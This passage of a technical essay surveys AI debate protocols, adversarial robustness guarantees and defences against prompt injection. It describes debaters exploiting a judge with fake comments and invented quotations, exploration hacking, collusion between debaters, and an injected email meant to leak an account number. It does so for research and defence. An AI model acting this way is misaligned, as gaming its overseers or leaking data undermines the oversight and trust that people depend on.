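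The debates had no rule against obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. Bob knows by other means that the conclusion is false, but he can only pick a step to challenge at random. Alice therefore wins 999 of every 1,000 such debates on average, and training rewards her for the false answer. Bob would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding the flaw, which is more work than checking every step.

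For example, quick tests show that the number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which nobody finds a mistake, because honest arguments can look like this too. Suppose an honest Alice gives a long, correct argument, and a dishonest Bob says it must contain a flaw that he can't locate. Every step the judge checks is correct, but nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to spot the RSA trick, which looks quite different from an honest proof. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and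 saw no way for a judge to tell these from honest ones.

They concluded that the hope based on PSPACE was too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power, which is a much smaller set.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. In the example, she writes all 1,000 steps, Bob checks them all, and the judge looks only at the one Bob disputes. Bob never has to guess which unexplored branch contains the mistake, so an honest debater with limited computing power can always win.

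The drawback is that the debaters have to produce and check the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to making a programmer document why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If an argument splits into ten parts at each of nine levels, it has a billion steps at the bottom, whereas the original game needed only one path through the argument.

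### Prover-estimator debate

The same paper presents a way to keep the short path. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice wins points by showing that his probabilities are wrong. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
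2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
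5. Alice picks one subclaim, and items 2 to 4 repeat for it, with higher stakes each round.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it's equally likely to be any of them, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the original claim is false, so Alice earns nothing for inconsistency. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. Alice can't profit from the false subclaim because she doesn't know which one it is.

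An honest Alice also needs protection, because a dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore requires claims to be split in a stable way. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most *ρ*ε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. The favourable studies must therefore be wrong with an average probability of at least 1/4 before the conclusion is sure to flip, so *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion instead depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, one mistake in a randomly chosen subclaim is enough to overturn it. Each subclaim then has to be wrong only a tenth of the time,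 so *ρ* is 10.

The main theorem has two parts. *d* is the number of levels in the debate, and the stake in the final round is 1.

- Completeness: if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to split the question, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most P(her answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *η* gets smaller as Bob gets more computing power.

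An Alice who is right on 90% of questions therefore earns at most about 90% of what a fully honest one is guaranteed, as long as *η* is small enough. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't make up the difference with obfuscation or an unstable argument, though an honest Alice may lose the debate if her argument is unstable. The June 2025 version of the paper had an error in this theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

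The soundness result still requires a powerful Bob, whose strategy is a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. Irving described the condition as "B knows what A knows" in the discussion under his and Brown-Cohen's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and said it would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

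The theorem shows that such a Bob exists, but the proof constructs him using the correct answers. Nobody can do that for a question whose answer is unknown, so we would have to find him through training. The guarantee holds on average over questions and at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can.

### Honest arguments that still lose

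In reply to the announcement, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The problem posed in 2020 was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge by letting Bob defeat any unstable argument, so an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of necessary steps still loses. Irving agreed with this assessment.

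Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Or someone might design a protocol for telling whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if the argument had one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that improves the guarantee but doesn't provide either of these. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive to mistakes, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

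Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable are not, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a miscounted paper. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob can reject the split.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever Alice does. The table compares two arguments with three levels each:

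| Argument | Claims at the bottom | *ρ* | Chance of catching a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority of 99 papers at each level | 970,299 | 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
| Ten necessary steps at each level | 1,000 | 10 | at least 1 in 1,000 |

For the first argument, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a lie among nearly a million claims. For the second, Bob does no better than if he picked a step at random.

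This guarantee is much stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It covers every strategy for Alice on every individual question, and Bob needs to understand only how her argument fits together, not which parts are true. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. This whole approach therefore can't handle long, fragile arguments unless someone finds a way to use more than the verdicts.

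These theorems also assume that the human verdict at the bottom of the debate is correct. A commenter on the 2025 announcement asked what happens if people have a consistent bias, such as doubting every claim that sounds negative. Irving acknowledged that this could defeat the method and called it a big issue.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four key claims, and three of them depend on which strategies the debaters reach:

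| Claim | What it requires of the debaters' strategies |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | Training has reached strong play |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | The strong strategies within reach are honest ones |
| The agent won't become much less honest in use | Continued training keeps it near those strategies |
| The setting can tolerate some mistakes | Nothing, since this concerns the setting |

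The theorems about protocols support the second claim, but they don't show that training has reached equilibrium, which the first claim needs. The post that accompanied *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists exploration guarantees among the key assumptions, and Pfau's talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* also connects convergence to exploration.

The concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob never challenges false statements about one topic. He would win more often if he challenged them, but training strengthens only what he tries. His win rate levels off and the pair appears to have reached equilibrium, even though Bob could gain by changing his strategy. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create models that would persistently underperform on only some topics,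 to study this problem in debate.

Cooperation between the debaters would also break the premise. Alice and Bob could let each other's lies pass and take turns winning. Each would win half the time, as two equally matched honest debaters might, so no one could detect the cooperation from the win rates. A debater who cared only about winning the current debate would expose the other's lies. Cooperation therefore requires debaters who care about something else and who avoid exposing lies during training, even though doing so would be rewarded. It may be easier when one model plays both debaters, because their combined reward is the same whoever wins.

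### Training debaters against a weak judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael gave the first evidence that training language models to debate makes a judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They used reading comprehension questions with two possible answers. An earlier attempt had found no significant improvement in judge accuracy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate stops a model from learning to exploit its judge. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In ordinary training, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also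 played Bob, who wrote a critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, while Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version of the training that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
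| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The two-point gain matters less than debate's effect later in training. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and within the first third of training she did so in about 90% of solutions. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

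Debate shifted some of the exploitation of the judge to Bob. In early runs with no limit on his critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this with limits of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players, and they note that short critiques may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error.

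When they weakened the judge by removing its room to reason, Bob bluffed and often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. In the main experiment, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward increased only when Alice lost, and he learned to quibble even when her solution was correct. These rules differed from those of Irving and colleagues, who let both debaters defend the same answer.

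*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the smaller model Qwen3-30B became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training. They point out that the model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, which left less for an honest critic to do.

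In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues approximated training by generating several arguments and keeping the one that did best with the judge. They report that extra rounds of debate reduced exploitation of the judge in the settings where it occurred, but that improving both sides worked no better than improving only the proposer against an unchanging critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, unchanging critics did no better than no critic. So it is unclear whether debate needs an opponent that learns, as OpenAI's self-play training against prompt injection seemed to need.

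In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate itself, using questions about long texts. They report that the incentives went wrong in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Which critics help which judges?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critic helps. It uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, without training the debaters. In the comparison condition, one model proposed an answer and argued for it alone. In debate, a second copy of the model decided whether it agreed with the answer and gave its reasons. The last column shows how many percentage points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

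| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in every pair, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate helped in only three of the five. In those three, the critic was also better than the judge at classifying proposed answers as right or wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge classified answers about equally well, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the pattern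 fits the theory, since a critic who can't recognise a wrong answer can't expose a dishonest debater.

Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference here, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped a weakened judge. Rebuttals may have had less to correct here because the critics were untrained and hadn't learned to bluff.

Human judges may benefit more than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected decisions from 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser left it at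 about 50%. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance. Comparing them with the human judges isn't quite fair, because the AI judges started with far fewer mistakes to correct. The human judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options, so their judgments would be a very noisy training signal.

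### Opponents from outside the training pair

Kenton and colleagues tested each version of Alice against her current partner's slightly earlier and later versions from the same run, up to 5% of the training away. Both debaters improved at first, win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of the training, and there was no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. But these opponents had nearly the same weights as the current partners and had learned from the same debates. A Bob who does well against such similar versions of Alice could still lose to an Alice trained separately to exploit his weaknesses.

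Kenton and colleagues also prompted some debaters to mislead the judge. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, because solving the problems earned more reward. With the weakened judge, a Bob instructed to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. They call this a mild test and leave testing models that have learned to deceive for later work.

Elasky et al. and Carro et al. used untrained debaters, with the same model on both sides, so their results don't show how a trained debater copes with an unfamiliar opponent. In the pairs Elasky et al. tested, the judge also came from the same model family as the debaters. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about that work, they accept that a critic from the judge's model family may miss the same errors as the judge, and say they plan to test critics from other families.

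## When does protection extend to attackers nobody trained against?

A guarantee can cover attackers the method has never faced if an argument connects them to something the defender already knows or controls. The premise might be that new attackers have no abilities the old ones lacked, or that they lack the information, computing power or other means to succeed. The guarantee is justified only if that premise is true.

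### Containment

If every attacker in class *B* also belongs to class *A*, a guarantee against *A* covers *B*. With changes to images, checking this can be simple arithmetic. Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's *d* values by at most ε. The longest change, in ordinary ℓ2 length, moves every value by the full ε and has length

√(*d* · ε²) = ε√*d*.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the longest change is 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate that reaches 1.74 covers every such change, even if its designers never thought about ℓ∞ attacks. These are the radii needed for other budgets and for larger images:

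| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed, 3,072 values | ℓ2 radius needed, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

ℓ2 certificates often don't reach a radius of 1.74. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports average certified radii of 0.46, 0.75 and 1.18 for three CIFAR-10 classifiers with randomized smoothing. Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ ones is also wasteful, because an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 has to cover much more drastic changes as well, such as turning three values from 0 to 1. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converted ℓ2 certificates give state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

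When *B* lies inside *A*, a guarantee against *A* also applies to *B*, but with no more certainty than it had originally. For example, a converted smoothing certificate has the same small chance of being wrong as the original, typically below 0.1% according to *LipNeXt* (2026). If the original claim rests on a search of *A* that found no successful attack, containment gives little assurance about *B*, because the search may not have covered the part of *A* where *B* lies.

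### Simulation

Even when *B* lies outside *A*, it may be possible to convert each attacker *b* in *B* into an attacker *a* in *A* that does nearly as well:

P(*b* succeeds) ≤ P(*a* succeeds) + ε.

Any limit on the success of attackers in *A* then also applies to attackers in *B*, with ε added. Containment is the special case where *a* and *b* are the same attacker and ε is zero.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves a result of this kind for attackers who corrupt data. One attacker has to choose the corruption before anyone draws the data, and the other sees the data first. The paper shows that an algorithm that withstands the first attacker can also withstand the second if it is run on a random part of a larger sample.

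Suppose a bag holds 10,000 equally common types of token. An algorithm draws 300 tokens and estimates the number of types from the number of matching pairs, which should average about 4.5. The attacker may delete 2% of the data. An attacker who has to choose before the draw can remove some types from the bag, but this barely changes the number of pairs. An attacker who sees the 300 tokens can delete six of them, which is usually enough to break up every pair, so the algorithm estimates a vast number of types.

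Now suppose we draw 30,000 tokens, the attacker deletes 600, and the algorithm runs on 300 chosen at random from the rest. The large sample has about 45,000 matching pairs, far too many to remove with 600 deletions, and the attacker can't tell which tokens the algorithm will use.

The cost can be high. Blanc and Valiant's proof uses a sample whose size grows as

*n*⁴ (ln *k*)² / ε⁴,

where *n* is the original sample size and *k* is the number of ways the attacker can alter one data point. For *n* = 1,000, the first factor alone is a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable. Against the attacker who commits in advance, estimating the number of types takes a sample of roughly the square root of that number, but against the attacker who sees the data it takes roughly the number itself. With infinitely many possible data points, the conversion can fail altogether.

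Both attackers in the theorem may know the algorithm, and they differ only in whether they see the data. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a static attack on a language model is as good a test as an adaptive one. For jailbreaks, the closest thing to a simulation argument is the finding by Dabas and colleagues that new attacks often recombine old skills. But that finding covers only published attacks and doesn't provide a way to convert an arbitrary new attack into a known one.

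### Absence of information

Suppose a system holds a secret *A* and releases an output *Z*, and a reader uses *Z* to make a guess *G* about the secret. The data processing inequality is

I(*A*; *G*) ≤ I(*A*; *Z*),

where I again measures information in bits. No way of processing *Z* can produce more information about the secret than *Z* already contained. To prove it, write the information that *Z* and *G* together carry about *A* in two ways:

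I(*A*; *Z*) + I(*A*; *G* | *Z*) = I(*A*; *G*) + I(*A*; *Z* | *G*).

The reader computed *G* from *Z*, perhaps with some coin tosses, so *G* adds nothing to *Z* and the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

If *Z* is statistically independent of the secret, as it would be after perfect concept erasure, I(*A*; *Z*) is zero and no reader can do better than guessing, whatever their method. The inequality also limits the damage from a small leak, but the limit can allow more than the number of bits suggests. If the secret is yes or no with equal probability, an output carrying 0.01 bits about it could let a reader guess correctly up to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

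The argument applies only to readers who have nothing but *Z*. Suppose a system hides a secret bit by adding a random key bit and releasing only whether the sum is odd or even. The output is independent of the secret, but anyone who also has the key can recover the secret. To protect against readers with other information, the output must be independent of the secret given everything else they have. That other information may also reveal the secret directly. For example, erasing gender from the representation of a job application doesn't hide it from a reader who can see the applicant's first name.

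Useful systems often can't meet the premise. In computer security, a similar property called noninterference requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. The assistant violates noninterference because it reveals part of the user's calendar, even though the user wants it to.

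### Computational hardness

Cryptography usually makes secrets computationally impractical, rather than impossible, to extract. A typical security proof is a simulation argument that shows how to turn any attacker who breaks the system into a method for solving a certain mathematical problem. If that problem has no efficient solution, no efficient attacker can break the system, even with a strategy nobody has imagined.

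The guarantee is very broad, but it depends on the problem being hard, which nobody has proved for the problems in common use. People believe they are hard because many attempts to solve them have failed, which is the same kind of evidence as a clean red-team result. These attempts usually go on for much longer and more publicly than red-teaming, but there can still be too few of them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of such problems, and that too few people have studied even the older ones to be certain that no good attacks remain.

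HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, shows how such a premise can weaken. Its security rests on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, the problem of finding a hidden rotation that turns one regular grid of points into another. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000.

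Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's grid would help an attacker, but had left open whether anyone could find one. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key from HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applied known tools more thoroughly.

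The attack still takes exponential time, which is consistent with the broad premise that no efficient attack exists, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But users rely on a particular key size being safe, and the estimate of that size's security was badly wrong. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't affect other candidates for the standard.

A second case comes from cryptography. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

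They also say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Any assumption these weaknesses undermine was therefore already wrong while people relied on it. Both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

### Learning from sampled attackers

A defender who can't describe the attacker class might still learn from examples of its attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) worked out what such a defender can guarantee. In their setting, the attacker may make any change in a set *U*, and the learner has no description of *U*.

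First they give the learner a perfect attack oracle. For any classifier and labelled example, the oracle either returns a change in *U* that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The simplest learning algorithm works like this:

1. Take a classifier and ask the oracle to attack it on each training example.
2. Whenever an attack succeeds, give the altered example and its correct label to an online learner, an algorithm that updates its classifier after each mistake.
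3. Repeat with the updated classifier until every attack fails.

The loop ends if there is a limit on the number of mistakes the online learner can make. The best possible limit for a family of classifiers is its Littlestone dimension. Suppose each classifier is a cutoff on a line, with 1,024 possible positions. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range halves that range with every mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can be any real number, there is no limit.

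With a perfect oracle, a family is robustly learnable for every possible attacker class *U* exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Not knowing *U* therefore makes robust learning harder. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that when the learner knows *U*, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Real-number cutoffs are easy to learn in that setting.

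Perfect oracles are generally unattainable; PGD, for instance, can miss a harmful change. With an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee protection only against that attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt over time. A stronger attacker using changes from the same set *U* may succeed far more often.

The guarantee is broader when the defender can keep learning after deployment. If some classifier in the family resists every attack, and the defender sees each successful attack and its correct label, the total number of successes can't exceed the family's Littlestone dimension. This holds even if the attackers change or invent new methods. For the 1,024 cutoffs, attackers would succeed at most 10 times.

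For large models, the same reasoning gives a limit too high to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can be set in at most 2^(16 billion) ways, so halving the possibilities with each successful attack gives a limit of 16 billion successful attacks. Even a low limit is not reassuring if a single success would be catastrophic or if nobody notices the successes.

### Any input at all, if the model may abstain

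In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped the set *U*. Their attacker sees the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any test inputs with anything. But the defender sees the whole batch of test inputs before answering and may decline to classify some of them.

The defender trains a classifier *h*, then looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with *h* on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. The defender rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier turns up. At that point, *h* can't be wrong about many of the accepted inputs. If it were, the search would have found the true rule, which belongs to the family, fits the training data, and would disagree with *h* on those inputs. Most ordinary inputs are accepted because they resemble the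 training data, on which all these classifiers agree.

With *n* training examples, *n* test inputs and a family of VC dimension *d* (a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is), the share of test inputs that the defender gets wrong is at most about

√( (2*d*/*n*) · log₂ 2*n* ),

with high probability. The same limit applies to the share of the original, unaltered inputs that it would reject. If *d* is 10 and *n* is a million, both are about 2%.

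The guarantee depends on seeing the batch, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it a thousand times. Each copy looks normal alone, but together they form a cluster that stands out. The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the family and hasn't changed since training.

Abstaining can itself be a failure. In the example above, an attacker who replaces 30% of the inputs can cause the defender to reject up to about 32% of the batch, including nearly everything the attacker altered. That may be acceptable for an image filter with human reviewers, but not for a system that has to respond at once. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), also does not guarantee that its algorithms will classify slightly altered inputs correctly, because they may abstain on them.

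### Enforced limits

A threat model's list of permitted actions usually describes what attackers are assumed to do, without restricting what they can do. If it allows changes of up to 8/255, a real attacker can still make a change of 9/255. But a system's designer can sometimes prevent every attacker from taking an action by building software that blocks it.

This approach has become important against prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL, the system Debenedetti and colleagues present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), similarly keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans which tools to use.

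The limit has to be enforced by something the attacker can't influence. Telling a model never to email strangers assumes that the model will obey, and a prompt injection tries to change how the model behaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference with FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Before the agent does anything consequential, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark with suitable policies. When the checks were turned off, practical attacks got through FIDES and every other design tested.

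Dongol proved a guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Suppose an agent looks up its user's account number and then summarises an email that tells it to put the number in a web address and fetch it. If a monitor revokes the fetch tool as soon as the agent opens the email, the model may still try to follow the instruction, but the call will be blocked. The guarantee covers every wording of the injection and a very wide range of model behaviour, as long as each injection triggers a single tool call and the timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. The monitor must also permanently revoke every tool that an injection could call.

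The theorem guarantees that injections add no new leaks. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An injection adds a leak only if it lets an attacker distinguish secrets that the imaginary agent would not. This definition ignores how much easier an injection makes it to learn a secret. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell anyone whether a guessed PIN is correct. An injection that reveals the whole PIN adds no leak, because for any two PINs some guess would already distinguish them, even though the attacker now needs one message instead of thousands of guesses.

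Enforcement can fail in several other ways:

- The action may have another route. Dongol's proof requires every tool call to pass through the monitor, which isn't true if the agent also runs an unmonitored browser.
- An attack may arrive in one session and act in a later one. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping security labels attached to data that an agent stores between requests.
- A permission may be too broad. If a user approves the use of an email tool without approving the exact message, an injected call can use that approval to send private data.

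Enforcement also blocks useful actions. An agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it, and a monitor that blocked everything would pass Dongol's test but make the agent useless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby's own agent, which runs on software with machine-checked security proofs, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

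### Why a trend of transfer is weaker

Training on varied attacks has helped language models resist some attacks left out of training, but these results don't show that protection must extend to the next new attacker.

Suppose a defence withstands all 20 attack families its developers held back for testing. If they had drawn those families at random from a fixed pool, the zero-failure bound would suggest that at most about 14% of the pool could break the defence. But a real attacker doesn't choose at random, and the pool doesn't include families invented later.

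When an argument's premise is stated, critics can also check it. They can measure whether an ℓ2 certificate reaches 1.74, look for an unmonitored route out of an agent, or ask whether an honest debater's argument is stable. With a trend, the first warning may be the new attack that breaks it.

Montasser and colleagues leave open when a learner trained against one attacker will withstand a different one. One clue may be that many known jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing the same internal feature. To turn this into a guarantee, someone would have to show that no jailbreak can succeed without suppressing that feature, and that training blocks every way of suppressing it.

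## How should a claim of protection be worded?

Anyone who claims that an AI system is protected should state which attackers the claim covers, what those attackers would fail to do, and what evidence supports it. They should also identify the exact system and say what would make the claim no longer hold. Anthropic published many of these details about its models in 2026, but mostly in technical sections that people quote less often than the summaries.

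### The parts of a complete claim

An attacker class has five parts: goal, knowledge, access, permitted actions and budget. The attacker's goal is also the harm that the defence should prevent. A complete claim adds five more parts:

- Measure of success: what counts as a successful attack, who judges it, and how many tries the attacker gets.
- Basis: a proof, training against attacks, or a search that failed.
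- Held-out results: how the system did against kinds of attack that its developers left out of training.
- Version: the exact model, plus any filters and instructions around it.
- Voiding conditions: the changes or discoveries that would end the claim.

A measure of success can be precise but useless. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also separate the standard that defines harm, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks company policy, from the judge that applies it in a test. A claim of protection should name both, because the judge is often a rough substitute for the standard.

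A claim of protection should name the version it covers, because the same weights can be deployed with different defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Evidence that Fable is hard to jailbreak therefore doesn't apply to Mythos.

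Safeguards can also change in the weeks before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model. With its outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test of biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards also refused every request. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore true of only some variants.

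Developers may need to weaken a claim even when nobody has refuted the argument for it. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. If a developer lists in advance the conditions that would void a claim, readers can check whether an incident like this should change it.

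### Three loose claims, rewritten

All the systems, tests and figures in these rewrites are invented. A developer who calls an assistant "robust to jailbreaks" might instead write:

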